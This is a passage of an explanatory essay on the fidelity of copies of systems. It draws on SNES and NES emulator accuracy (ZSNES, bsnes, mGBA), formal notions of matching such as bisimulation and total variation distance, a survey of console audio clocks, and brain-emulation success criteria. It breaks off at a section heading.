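# How much detail a copy of a system needs: emulators, circuit simulations, neuron models and distilled neural networks

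## What it means to copy a system, and what fidelity measures

A copy of a system is a second system, usually in another medium, that behaves like the first. Programmers write software that stands in for old game consoles, chip designers simulate circuits before a factory makes them, neuroscientists model nerve cells on computers, and machine-learning engineers train small neural networks to answer the way large ones do. None of these copies reproduces everything in its original, so whoever builds one has to choose which low-level details to keep. The choice is hard because some details take a lot of computing time to reproduce but have no visible effect, while others look trivial but turn out to matter.

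The Super Nintendo, a game console of the early 1990s, has two well-known emulators, programs that let one computer run software written for another, and they differ widely in how closely they reproduce the hardware. ZSNES ran on ordinary home PCs of the 1990s. Boing Boing's *Legendary emulator ZSNES rewritten from scratch* describes finishing the game *Secret of Mana* with it on a 133 MHz Pentium, though not very smoothly. The developer of bsnes set out to reproduce the hardware itself. Slashdot's *A Quest For the Perfect SNES Emulator* carried an estimate that this kind of accuracy may need a processor running at up to 3 GHz, more than 800 times the clock speed of the console's own main processor, which ran at about 3.58 MHz. In 2007, near.sh's *State of Emulation II*, by the same developer, gave the requirement for bsnes as an Intel Core 2, a recent processor at the time, or better.

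The extra computing in a more accurate emulator can fix errors that most players never minded. In the opening of a *Legend of Zelda* game, for example, three golden triangles spin into place. In ZSNES, a Super Nintendo emulator, they stop too soon because its version of the processor runs well over 40 percent too fast. The developer of mGBA, an emulator for Nintendo's handheld Game Boy Advance, calls ZSNES wildly inaccurate but grants that it ran most popular games well enough for most people.

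### Levels of detail

The gap between the two emulators comes largely from their level of detail, meaning the smallest parts and time steps that a copy represents explicitly. A good example is the MOS 6502, a simple 8-bit processor. The Super Nintendo's predecessor, the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), uses a version of it.

At the lowest level, the 6502 is about 3,500 transistors, each a switch that connects or disconnects two wires. One level up, those transistors form about 1,400 logic gates, small circuits that each compute something simple, such as whether both of two inputs are on (both counts are from Wojtowicz (2015), *Java Based Transistor Level CPU Simulation Speedup Techniques*). The next level is clock cycles. A clock signal ticks one to two million times a second, and the chip settles into a new state at each tick. A description at this level lists which number the chip reads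 or writes on each tick. The level above that is instructions, the commands that a programmer writes. Adding a number from memory to a running total typically takes three ticks: one to fetch the command, one to fetch the address of the number, and one to fetch the number. An instruction-level copy does the addition in one step and moves its clock forward by three ticks. The top level is the game on the screen.

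Each step down to a finer level of detail takes more computing time, because the copy has more parts to update and has to update them more often. Wojtowicz notes that instruction-level copies often run faster than the original machine. After much optimization, his own transistor-level 6502 ran at 3,200 to 3,500 ticks a second, about 300 to 600 times slower than the chip. *perfect6502*, another transistor-level program, written in C, runs at a thirtieth of the speed of a 1 MHz chip on a high-end 2020 processor.

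*Pruning the Unchangeable* (Li, 2026) describes AprVisual, a program that simulates the whole NES console as roughly 26,800 transistors. Each half-tick of the master clock sets off changes that spread through the wiring in about twelve waves, on average, before it settles. Along the way, the program re-examines roughly 420 electrical nodes, and in four out of five of these checks nothing has changed. A real NES goes through nearly 43 million half-ticks a second, according to the *AprVisual* project page (erspicu), so keeping up would take about 18 billion checks a second. Li's program gets through 136,000 half-ticks a second, so it needs about five seconds to simulate each picture that the console draws in a sixtieth of a second.

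The parts of a console all act at once, but a program mostly has to simulate them one after another. Finer time steps therefore also slow an emulator by making it switch between parts more often. HotHardware's *MetalNES Is The Ultimate NES Emulator But Your PC Isn't Fast Enough* describes two emulators by Icer Addis with very different levels of detail. NESticle ran most NES games acceptably on a 486 PC in the 1990s, while MetalNES, written decades later, simulates the console transistor by transistor and takes minutes to produce each picture.

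The main reason to build a lower-level copy, even when an instruction-level one plays the games, is that higher levels require the builder to understand more. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a study of what it would take to copy a brain in software, points out that lower levels need more computing power while higher levels need more knowledge. To write an instruction-level copy of the 6502, you must know what every instruction does, including the odd cases. A transistor-level copy needs the wiring diagram and the rule for a switch, and it reproduces the odd cases without you having to specify them.

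Sandberg and Bostrom also explain that a copy can leave out finer detail when there is scale separation, meaning that the large, slow processes differ enough in size or speed from the small, fast ones that they don't depend on the small ones' details. The electric currents in a computer vary constantly, but its logic depends only on whether a wire counts as on or off, so a copy can ignore the exact currents. A turbulent fluid has no such gap, so predicting its large swirls requires simulating the small ones too. Nobody knows where the gap lies in a brain, or whether there is one. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven candidate levels, from high-level modules of thought down to quantum interactions, and treat the existence of a usable cut-off as an assumption on which brain emulation depends.

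Neuroscientists often use a coarser, three-level scheme from the vision researcher David Marr. The computational level is the task, the algorithmic level is the procedure that carries it out, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. For the 6502 these might be addition, adding digit by digit with a carry, and the transistors. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), which aims to transfer useful properties of the brain to AI systems, advises against committing to any single level. It argues that detailed simulation is years away and inefficient, but that a purely abstract model may leave out whatever produces the desired property.

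### Behavior, fidelity and tolerance

Whether a copy "behaves like" its original depends on who is looking and at what. Behavior here means what a stated observer can record of a system's outputs for a stated set of inputs. The Super Nintendo game *Air Strike Patrol* shows why the definition has to include the observer. The game changes the screen's brightness partway through drawing certain lines, which creates a translucent shadow beneath the player's plane. Older emulators drew each line at a single brightness, so the shadow vanished. near.sh's *State of Emulation III* (2010) reports that nobody had noticed, since the game seemed to play fine. But the shadow marks where the bombs will land, so the game is harder without it. The copy matched the original for a casual observer, but not for anyone comparing it with a real console.

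Fidelity is how closely the copy's behavior matches the original's, and tolerance is the largest difference that still counts as a match. Sandberg and Bostrom give a version in symbols. Let the original have a state x(t) at time t. Its next state depends on the input I and its present state, and its output depends on its state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The copy has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. Start it in nearly the same state as the original and give it the same inputs. It counts as a match if the difference between the two stays below some small number ε. (In their wording it is the outputs that must match, although the inequality they print compares the states.)

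A tolerance of zero is usually out of reach, and often meaningless. Even two Super Nintendos differ slightly, because the crystals that drive their clocks are not identical. Chaotic systems are harder to copy, since any initial difference, however small, keeps growing until it exceeds any chosen ε. Sandberg and Bostrom think brains are probably chaotic, and suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that the copy follows a path the original could have taken.

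Fidelity is different from performance, which is how well a system does some task, and a change to a copy often improves one without improving the other. In April 2026, two of the original developers of the Super Nintendo emulator ZSNES announced a successor, Super ZSNES. Its features include sharper graphics and special enhancements for individual games (Time Extension, *No Vibe Coding*, 2026). A player may prefer the result, but the emulator is a worse copy of the console whenever those features are on. Purists can turn them all off (Medley, *From the ashes*, 2026).

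Greater fidelity can also mean worse performance for anyone who just wants a clean picture. On a real Super Nintendo, the program *Goodbye, Anthrox* draws a line of garbage at the left edge of the screen because it switches off part of the picture slightly too late. After the emulator bsnes began drawing pixel by pixel, the garbage appeared there too.

An emulator is also inaccurate if it accepts what the real machine would reject. A real NES accepts data for its video memory only in the gap between pictures, or while the program has switched drawing off. NESdev, a community reference for NES programmers, notes that the emulator NESticle accepted it at any time. Games already on sale ran fine because their makers had tested them on the console, but someone writing a new game with NESticle could finish it and then find that it failed on the real machine. NESdev therefore defines accuracy by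 how well an emulator reproduces the console's output on an arbitrary, unknown program, which is a much harder standard than running a list of popular titles.

### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the original's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. In the symbols above, the copy is an emulation if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabeling of the states.

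Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model (a program that learns to produce text from examples) trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions and can produce a convincing new entry. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far less information than is needed to determine its writer's brain, so a great many different brains are compatible with it.

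The example combines two problems: the model has seen only a small sample of the person's behavior, and it is not built like a brain. More text would reduce the first problem but not the second. It would also make the second harder to detect, because a simulation trained on enough text might pass every question anyone thought to ask. Internal causes would still matter, because the simulation could differ from the person on questions nobody has asked yet.

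A model could match the causes of the brain's activity, with the right kinds of parts in the right arrangement, and still predict that activity badly. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for calling something a brain emulation, and treat faithfulness as a separate quantity to measure afterwards.

Whether a copy is an emulation or a simulation depends on the level of detail considered. ZSNES works through a game's instructions roughly as the console would, so it is an emulation at the level of instructions, but only a simulation at the level of transistors because nothing in it corresponds to a transistor. Emulator programmers call it high-level emulation when they replace a component with their own code that has the same visible effect, but in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms the replacement is a simulation.

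### Neurons and neural networks

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other neurons across contact points called synapses. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fiber to the next neurons. Most neurons signal this way, so modelers usually try to match the number and timing of spikes. The simplest models, called integrate-and-fire, add up the incoming signals, fire at the threshold and reset. Hodgkin-Huxley models also track the ion channels, pores in the membrane whose opening and closing produce the spike. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments, each with its own voltage.

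An artificial neural network, which resembles this only loosely, is a program made of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. Many networks output a list of probabilities, such as 70 percent cat, 20 percent fox and 10 percent dog, and the most likely entry is the top answer. Unlike a brain, a network can be fully inspected and easily copied exactly by anyone who has the file of weights. People generally make inexact copies to get something that is smaller or takes less computation to run.

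One way to copy a neural network is distillation, in which engineers train a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the first, the teacher. The student usually has fewer weights, and it learns from the teacher's answers instead of, or as well as, the correct ones. Its insides need not resemble the teacher's, so it is a simulation in the sense above. A simple measure of its fidelity is agreement, the share of inputs on which student and teacher give the same top answer. Suppose the teacher gets 90 of 100 questions right and the student 92. The student performs better, but these scores don't determine agreement. It could be as high as 98 percent, if all eight of the student's mistakes match the teacher's, or as low as 82 percent, if the two never err on the same question.

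### The order of the work

Anyone making a copy does best to first state which inputs and which observer matter, and how large a difference is acceptable. A speedrunner who counts fractions of a second and a parent reliving *Secret of Mana* need different emulators, and engineering alone can't determine which one to build. The right level of detail depends on this target, as well as on scale separation, computing time and what the builder knows. The choice is a guess until someone tests it by removing a detail and checking whether the behavior stays within tolerance. Any claim that the copy behaves like the original is only as reliable as the inputs tested and the care taken in comparing the results. For example, people played *Air Strike Patrol* for years in emulators that left out its shadow.

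## Stating which behavior must match, for whom, and how closely

The claim that a copy behaves the same as the original is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs, the observer and the tolerance, because changing any one of these can affect whether the copy counts as a match.

In symbols, a target has three parts: a set S of input sequences, a function h that turns a system's full output into whatever the observer records, and a tolerance ε. Write O_s for everything the original puts out when given the inputs s, and O*_s for what the copy puts out. The copy meets the target if

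distance( h(O_s), h(O*_s) ) ≤ ε  for every s in S.

Take the Super Nintendo emulator bsnes and three people who might use it.

The first user just wants to play. She runs a few dozen popular games, judges them by eye and ear, and tolerates many differences from the original console. She may even like the differences. Near, who developed the emulator bsnes, describes some of them in *State of Emulation V* (near.sh, 2019). bsnes can overclock the emulated console's processors to get rid of slowdown, and it can make the delay between a button press and its effect shorter than on a real console.

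The second user is a speedrunner, someone who tries to finish games as fast as possible, and he replays recorded inputs. A tool-assisted speedrun is a list of button presses that its makers work out in an emulator, often frame by frame (a frame is one picture on the screen). A device can then feed the list to a real console to prove that the run doesn't depend on a quirk of the emulator. *Deliciously synchronizing the SNES' APU to its CPU clock*, a guide to modifying consoles for this purpose, explains that such lists usually can't adapt. If a door opens one frame late, the next button press may come too early, and the rest of the run fails. This user therefore needs exact timing whenever the game reads the controller, but he doesn't need the colors on the screen to be correct.

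The third user is an archivist, who wants a record of the machine that will outlast it. Her inputs include anything anyone could plug in, even impractical setups such as Near's example of a four-player adapter with a light gun in the last socket, where only the gun's buttons would work. The archivist also observes more than the other two users, because she reads the source code, which Near intended as hardware documentation. Features that please the casual player make that code harder to read and maintain. Near eventually stopped trying to serve everyone with one program and split it into bsnes, which is fast and convenient, and higan, which tries to cover every case.

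Whether a copy matches can also depend on how long the input runs. Alyosha, an emulator programmer who replays recorded runs on real consoles, tested a run of a fan-made Mario game in which the player must not hit a yellow switch. Alyosha raised the emulator's audio clock very slightly and replayed the run. Nothing looked wrong for 25 minutes, and then Mario hit the switch, so a 20-minute test would have missed the problem.

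### Three kinds of match

The simplest kind of match is identical output, meaning that the copy's output O*(t) equals the original's output O(t) for every input sequence in S and every moment t. If S is a short list, you can check this by running both systems and comparing the recordings, but the result covers only the sequences on the list. The definition doesn't work if the original can respond differently to the same input sequence, because then there is no single recording to compare with.

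Bisimulation is stricter. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other, starting from matching states. To show this, you draw up a relation R that pairs states x of the original with states X of the copy. The starting states must be a pair, and every pair (x, X) must meet three conditions:

- x and X give the same output.
- If the original can go from x to x′ on some input, the copy can go from X to some X′ on that input, and (x′, X′) is also a pair.
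- If the copy can go from X to X′ on some input, the original can go from x to some x′ on that input, and (x′, X′) is also a pair.

Every matching step ends in another pair of states, so the argument can be repeated to cover input sequences of any length, including untested ones. This requires knowing the internal workings of both systems. Bisimulation is still looser than the one-to-one relabeling of states in Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation. For example, a bisimilar copy can leave out a memory cell that nothing ever reads, so that many states of the original pair with one state of the copy.

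When a system involves chance, bisimulation can distinguish a copy from the original even if their outputs have the same probabilities. Suppose a game decides at random whether a monster comes from the left or the right, and decides when the player opens a door. A copy makes the same random choice when the player switches it on. A single playthrough can't reveal the difference, since left and right are equally likely in both. But suppose an observer saves the complete state of each machine just before the door opens and reloads it twenty times. In the original, the monster can come from either side on each reload. In the copy, it always comes from the same side because the saved state already contains the choice, so the two are not bisimilar.

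The third kind of match compares probabilities. If the original gives each possible output y with probability P(y), and the copy gives it with probability Q(y), the total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two systems never give the same output. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems assign to any one event.

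For example, Alyosha found that after a text box closes in *Mega Man X* on a real console, the moment when the player can act again varies within a window of about three frames, because the audio clock is irregular. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| | First frame | Second frame | Third frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real console | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Emulator A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
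| Emulator B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For emulator A, the differences from the console are 0.15, 0 and 0.15. They add up to 0.30, and the distance is half of that, 0.15. For emulator B, the differences are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, so the distance is 0.50.

These numbers determine how well an observer could tell the systems apart. If a coin flip selects either the console or the emulator and the observer sees one text box from it, the best possible rate of guessing correctly is (1 + TV)/2, or 57.5 percent for emulator A and 75 percent for emulator B. More observations make the task easier. A real console has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the middle frame ten times in a row, so after ten text boxes an observer would almost certainly identify emulator B. A statistical tolerance therefore has to specify the number of observations.

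Emulator B never does anything a real console couldn't do, so it passes the looser standard Sandberg and Bostrom suggest for brains. It would still be bad for practice, because the player would learn a timing that the console produces only half the time.

Total variation ignores the size of an error. A text box that always closes one frame late and one that always closes a minute late are both at distance 1 from a box that always closes on time. For clocks and other measured quantities, stating the tolerance in frames or hertz is usually more useful.

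### The original's own variation

Suppose two genuine Super Nintendo consoles differ by D on some measurement. A test with a tolerance smaller than D would reject one console as a copy of the other, so an emulator that fails the test isn't necessarily any worse than a real console. An emulator tuned to within ε of the first console is still at least D − ε away from the second. Once ε is smaller than D, extra precision goes into reproducing the peculiarities of one machine. That can be worth doing if that machine is the target, but it doesn't make a better copy of the Super Nintendo in general.

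Systems other than consoles vary too. Individual 6502 chips differ, a neuron's spike timing varies when an experimenter repeats a stimulus, and a language model can answer the same question in different ways.

The Super Nintendo can behave differently even from one start to the next, mainly because it has two clocks that nothing keeps in step. *The hearts of the Super Nintendo* (Sanglard, 2024) explains that a quartz crystal sets the pace for the main processor and the graphics chips, while a less precise ceramic resonator sets it for the audio chips. The modification guide describes a team's attempt to remove this variation by rebuilding the console. The team first replaced both clocks with signals from a single source. With some further workarounds, this made *Donkey Kong Country 2* replay reliably, but *Super Metroid* still failed. They then made all the chips restart together, always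 at the same point in the cycle of the two clocks, but the console still showed about twenty different patterns of behavior. They traced these to counters inside an audio chip that start at random values, and made the main processor wait until the audio side had settled. Even then, the console didn't seem fully repeatable.

Consoles also differ from each other in design. In the NESdev forum thread *Looking for CPU<->SMP interface timing test ROM*, posters count two major revisions of the main processor and three of one graphics chip. The first processor revision has a bug that can crash the console when two kinds of memory transfer finish at about the same moment. An emulator that never crashes there matches the later consoles in this respect, but not the early ones. The opening music of *Soul Blader* is choppy on some consoles and fine on others, because its music routine reads memory that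 it never filled, and the contents of that memory at power-on vary between chips. The correct sound therefore depends on which console is being copied.

In 2019 Near judged that real Super Nintendos differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the best emulators. Near gave no measurements, but had spent fifteen years testing consoles. If Near was right, making emulators more accurate would bring little overall improvement, though many individual errors could remain.

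### A survey of audio clocks

The audio clock is the best-measured case of this variation. Its resonator should run at 24.576 MHz, which the audio chip divides by 768 to get 32,000 sound samples a second. 404 Media's *Super Nintendo Hardware Is Running Faster as It Ages* reports that emulator developers had noticed by 2007 that some consoles ran faster than this, and that emulators now generally use 32,040 Hz.

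On February 26, 2025, Alan Cecil, who runs TASBot, a robot that plays recorded runs on real consoles, asked Super Nintendo owners to run a test program and send in their results. Early reports of the survey disagree. The fullest, TASBot's post of March 6 (reproduced in Nintendo Wire, 2025), gives an average of 32,076 Hz over 143 responses. Warmed-up consoles ranged from 31,965 to 32,182 Hz, a spread of 217 Hz, while warming up a console added only 8 Hz on average. Hackaday gave the same average with a wider range, up to 32,349 Hz, but no sample size.

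An average of 32,076 Hz is 0.24 percent above the 32,000 Hz specification, which puts the music about 1.4 seconds ahead after ten minutes. An emulator at the usual setting of 32,040 Hz would end up about 0.7 seconds behind the average console. Two real consoles at opposite ends of the range would be about four seconds apart, so the usual setting is well within the hardware's own variation. A setting of 32,000 Hz is also inside the range, but close to the slow end. That is one reason not to treat the whole range as a tolerance, and another is that a single odd console can stretch it.

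Hardly any player would notice. The pitch rises by about a twenty-fifth of a semitone, and the game keeps its speed because the picture depends on the other clock. The audio clock does affect loading, when the main processor sends sound data across and may have to wait for the audio side. Cecil talked to speedrunners and concluded that even a fast console wouldn't save a whole second over a full run, which is probably reassuring to most of them. *Consoles Can Go Faster, Too*, from the speedrunning newsletter The Gold Split, points out that some leaderboards record times to the millisecond, and leaves open whether the clock could decide a close finish in a long game.

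The effect is large for recorded inputs. Alyosha found that a *Super Metroid* run had problems when the emulated rate went from 32,040 to 32,045 Hz, a change of one part in 6,400. The consoles in the survey varied over a range more than forty times as wide. No fixed setting can make an emulator match every console closely enough for this user, and more accurate code wouldn't change that.

He can change the target instead. Alyosha suggests having the playback device monitor the video signal and wait for a certain pixel to change color before it sends the next button press. The button presses then respond to the game instead of following a fixed list, so a delay of a frame or two no longer matters. This should work for *Mega Man X*, where the only problem is the timing of text boxes closing and explosions ending. It would not help with a run that needs the emulator and the console to agree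 on every clock cycle.

### Do the consoles speed up with age?

The evidence that Super Nintendos get faster as they age, as most headlines about the survey said, is much weaker than the evidence that they differ. It consists mainly of three rising numbers, which are the specified 32,000 Hz, the 32,040 Hz used by emulators, and the 2025 average of 32,076 Hz. Only the last is an average over a known number of consoles. The first is a design figure. A Hackaday reader objected that nobody knows how many consoles were measured to get the second, or how it was chosen. TechSpot traces it to unofficial documentation from 2003. CkRtech, a poster on an audio forum, found the same number on an oscilloscope in a guide to modifying the console, which sounds like a measurement of a single machine.

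The consoles may always have run a little fast and varied this much, with nobody measuring enough of them to notice. The Gold Split and TechSpot both raise this possibility. Cecil's request also stated the hypothesis before asking for data, which may have affected who replied, though it is hard to see how it could have affected what the test program measured.

Sanglard notes that ceramic resonators drift over time, so an ageing effect would be unsurprising. Temperature looks too weak to explain the whole gap, since even going from frozen to room temperature changed the rate by only 32 Hz in the team's test. A Hackaday reader suggested that the quartz crystal might be slowing down instead, which would make the audio clock look fast by comparison. Another replied that the crystal also times the television signal, so the picture would lose its color or disappear if the crystal drifted by much.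 Measuring the same consoles again in ten or twenty years would settle the matter.

The answer makes no difference to today's player, but it matters to an archivist. If the clocks have sped up, an emulator at 32,040 Hz may be closer to the console people bought in the 1990s than most surviving consoles are. The archivist would then have to decide whether to preserve the console as it was in the 1990s or as it is now.

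### Targets for a copy of a brain

Anyone who wants to copy a brain also has to state which behavior must match, for whom, and how closely, but the original is less well understood. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap addresses this with a graded list of success criteria.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of everything in the brain at a certain size scale, with its properties and interactions |
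| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of the whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and inventory combined, so that the low-level parts of this brain each have an entry |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as sleeping and waking states |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behavior and learning ability typical of the species |
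| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, and more like that brain's than any other brain's is |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a certain social role, such as a normal human job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

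The first three entries involve no behavior, and Sandberg and Bostrom count them only as milestones. At level 4, a model of a mouse may differ from any given mouse as much as mice differ from each other. At level 5, the copy has to be closer to its own original than any other brain is. The step between the two levels is like the difference between copying any Super Nintendo and copying a particular one. For an animal, Sandberg and Bostrom add that someone who knew it should be able to recognize it in the copy.

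Whether a copy meets level 6a depends heavily on the observer. An employer who needs the accounts done might be satisfied long before the person's family is. In the limiting case, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a personalized Turing test, in which people who know the person can't tell whether the person or the copy is answering. When Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Randal Koene, a participant in the workshop behind the roadmap, about how much detail a brain emulation would need, Muehlhauser specified 6a as the target so that they could leave consciousness out of it. Levels 6b and 6c can't be stated in terms of inputs, observer and tolerance, at least not in any way that people agree on. Sandberg and Bostrom label them philosophical, say that it isn't obvious how the three parts of level 6 relate to each other or whether levels 4 and 5 would guarantee them, and concentrate on levels 1 to 5.

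Even for those levels, the list doesn't give numbers, such as how many sleep states make a "substantial range" or how similar they have to be. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still named the lack of standardized evaluation criteria as one of the field's main problems. The first standard benchmarks test how well a model predicts a brain's future activity from its past activity and its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues also want tests of behavior in a body and of how the model responds to deliberate disturbances, such as silencing chosen neurons. These disturbances add to the set of inputs and can distinguish models that fit recordings of undisturbed activity equally well.

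## Choosing a level of detail for a game console emulator

Emulator developers mostly choose between four levels of detail: high-level emulation, low-level emulation in whole instructions, cycle-count accuracy and cycle accuracy. Simulating a console's transistors would be more detailed still, but it is far too slow for playing games. The four levels don't form a perfectly neat scale, because "high-level" and "low-level" refer to whether the emulator runs a component's own program, while the two kinds of cycle accuracy refer to how closely it synchronizes the components. Many emulators also mix levels. For example, Dolphin, which emulates Nintendo's GameCube and Wii, runs the main processor's own instructions. According to Emulation General Wiki's *High/Low level emulation*, it replaces Starlet, a second processor in the Wii that handles files, networking and the wireless controllers, with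 native code.

### High-level emulation

A high-level emulator replaces a whole component with native code, which the PC runs directly. mGBA's developer names the GameCube's sound processor as a typical candidate, along with the system software of two handhelds, the PlayStation Portable and the Nintendo 3DS, because these differ little from one game to the next. For example, when a game calls the system software to save, the console runs a long series of instructions to store the data. A high-level emulator writes a file on the PC and returns a success result to the game, without reproducing the console's intermediate steps or the time they took.

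The savings are greatest in 3D graphics, because the emulator can hand the drawing to the PC's graphics card instead of imitating the console's chip in software. Near gave some figures in Ars Technica's *Accuracy takes power* (2011). UltraHLE, the first Nintendo 64 emulator to run commercial games, needed a 350 MHz PC, while two accurate emulators of the much older NES, Nestopia and Nintendulator, needed 800 MHz and 1.6 GHz. *Mario 64* therefore took less computing power than the original *Mario Bros.*

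Replacing a console's original program with a high-level version mainly breaks timing. mGBA's developer says it is nearly impossible to keep the replacement in step with the rest of the machine, and that early replacements are often full of bugs that running the original program would have avoided. Drawing at a higher resolution than the console also makes the seams between textures more obvious, and sometimes reveals parts of a scene that the makers never meant anyone to see.

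Besides being faster, high-level emulation doesn't need a copy of the emulated component's own program. That program can be hard to extract from the hardware, and copyright prevents the emulator's author from distributing it.

### Low-level emulation in whole instructions

An instruction-level emulator reads the component's own program and carries out one instruction at a time. It keeps the contents of memory and the result of every instruction, but leaves out the steps within each instruction. The simplest versions only approximate how long each instruction takes. Home PCs in the 1990s were fast enough to run this kind of emulator.

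Near estimated that most games appear to run normally with timing errors of up to 20 percent. A typical game does the work for one picture and then waits for the signal that the next picture is due, so a processor that runs too fast mostly waits longer. This is why games could run well on ZSNES even though its processor was too fast. But the *Zelda* triangles stopped too soon because the pace of their animation depends on the processor's speed.

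Other errors affect gameplay. Near, then writing as byuu, listed about two dozen in *Why Accuracy Matters* (2011), almost all of them in ZSNES. Battles in *Star Ocean* run at about twice the proper speed in some emulators, which makes them much harder. *Earthworm Jim 2* sends its sound effects to the audio hardware in the short gaps between the lines of the picture, and if an emulator gets those gaps wrong, the game has no sound effects.

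### Cycle-count accuracy

In a cycle-count accurate emulator, every operation takes the right number of clock cycles but runs from start to finish without interruption. Timing can therefore be wrong only where the operations of different components overlap. The Game Boy Advance emulator mGBA is cycle-count accurate, although many people believe it is cycle accurate.

mGBA's developer uses a simple machine to show how. Every processor operation takes two cycles, and on every cycle the graphics chip reads a value from memory and draws it as one pixel. Suppose (the colors are invented for illustration) that one memory cell holds the color to draw, which is blue, and that the processor starts an operation to change it to red. It works out the address in the first cycle and stores the new color in the second. On the real machine, this happens:

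1. In cycle 1, the processor works out the address. The cell is still blue, so pixel 1 is blue.
2. In cycle 2, the processor stores red. The graphics chip then reads red, so pixel 2 is red.

An emulator that treats the operation as one unit does both halves at once, so the cell is red before it draws either pixel. It then moves the clock forward two cycles and draws the two pixels that are due. Both come out red, so pixel 1 is wrong. If it draws the pixels before running the operation, both come out blue and pixel 2 is wrong.

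| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real machine | blue | red |
| Emulator, processor first | red | red |
| Emulator, graphics first | blue | blue |

The operation takes two cycles in every row, so a test that only measured its length would find nothing wrong.

Cycle-count emulators reduce timing errors by backdating hardware events. If a timer runs out halfway through an instruction, the emulator handles it after the instruction but dates it to the correct cycle, so the delays don't add up. Pixel 1 still comes out wrong, because the blue is gone by the time the emulator draws. Such conflicts are rare on newer consoles, whose designers included protections that keep components from interfering with each other, and mGBA's developer considers cycle-count accuracy almost always good enough for these consoles.

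Games for the Nintendo DS, a handheld console, send drawing commands to the graphics chip through a queue of limited length. If the queue is full, the processor freezes partway through the instruction that is writing to it until the graphics chip removes a command. How long the instruction takes therefore depends on what another chip does in the meantime.

medusa, a DS emulator by mGBA's developer, can't freeze in the middle of an instruction. For a single command there is an easy way around this: medusa sets the command aside and holds back the next instruction until the queue has room. But some of the processor's instructions write several values in a row. If a game sends three commands and there is room for one, the console writes the first and stalls with two still to go. As of 2017, medusa handled this by processing enough of the queue on the spot to make room. The commands all get through,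 but some of them leave the queue too early, and the processor doesn't lose the time it should. The developer acknowledged that this breaks even cycle-count accuracy and would need fixing.

### Cycle accuracy

In a cycle-accurate emulator, everything happens on the right cycle relative to everything else. Its author has to know what each instruction does on each cycle, which manufacturers often don't document, and the program has to save the state of half-finished instructions while it switches to another component and back.

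In 2007, Near thought all this switching would be too slow. bsnes already ran the Super Nintendo's main and audio processors cycle by cycle, but it drew the picture a whole line at a time, about 15,750 times a second. Drawing each pixel at the right moment would mean keeping two processors in step more than ten million times a second. Near explained on near.sh that the switching alone would take a mid-range Pentium 4 over 1.2 seconds for every second of play. Near initially expected a pixel renderer to make the emulator 200 to 300 percent slower. The renderer finished in 2010 made bsnes only about 40 percent slower, because Near had found a way to let the processor and the video chips run out of step and synchronize only when necessary.

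The pixel renderer brought back the missing shadow in *Air Strike Patrol*. When the console reaches the edge of the shadow while drawing a line, an interrupt (a signal that makes the processor leave its current work and run a short routine) causes the game to lower the screen's brightness, and the game raises it again a moment later. An emulator that draws whole lines can't reproduce the shadow because it uses one brightness value for the entire line. If it takes the value before or after the dip, the line has no shadow, and if it takes the value during the dip, the whole line is dark.

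Near had not expected this. In 2007, Near wrote that a more precise renderer would not fix any games, because bsnes could already run them all.

The SA-1, an extra processor inside the cartridges of some games, including *Super Mario RPG* and *Kirby's Dream Land 3*, poses a similar problem. It runs at 10.7 MHz and shares the cartridge's memory chips with the console's own processor. When both want the same chip, the SA-1 has to wait. According to a post in the forum thread *SNES emulator speed vs NES emulator speed*, an emulator would have to run the SA-1 one cycle at a time to reproduce these waits, checking on each cycle what the other processor is accessing.

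In 2016 Near thought that no processor of the day could emulate these delays at full speed. Then Vitor Vilela wrote speed tests that measured them and showed that bsnes and other emulators had the timing badly wrong. Near then tried to emulate the delays and, as near.sh reported in 2019, got the timing about 99 percent accurate but lost about 20 percent in speed. That was a lot for higan, which already struggled on all but the fastest PCs.

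Near, who knew the hardware better than almost anyone, twice overestimated how much finer detail would slow an emulator down. Emulator authors who reject a level of detail because they expect it to be too slow could easily be making the same mistake. Near also had a rule of thumb that doubling an emulator's accuracy roughly halves its speed, but it is hard to apply because accuracy has no unit.

An emulator's speed also depends heavily on how its author writes the program. mGBA's developer attributes a good part of higan's slowness to Near's decision to keep the code readable as documentation. mGBA's emulation of the original Game Boy aims for cycle accuracy and is quite fast. It runs operations in batches, and splits a batch only when another component needs to act in the middle of it.

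### Values that no program wrote

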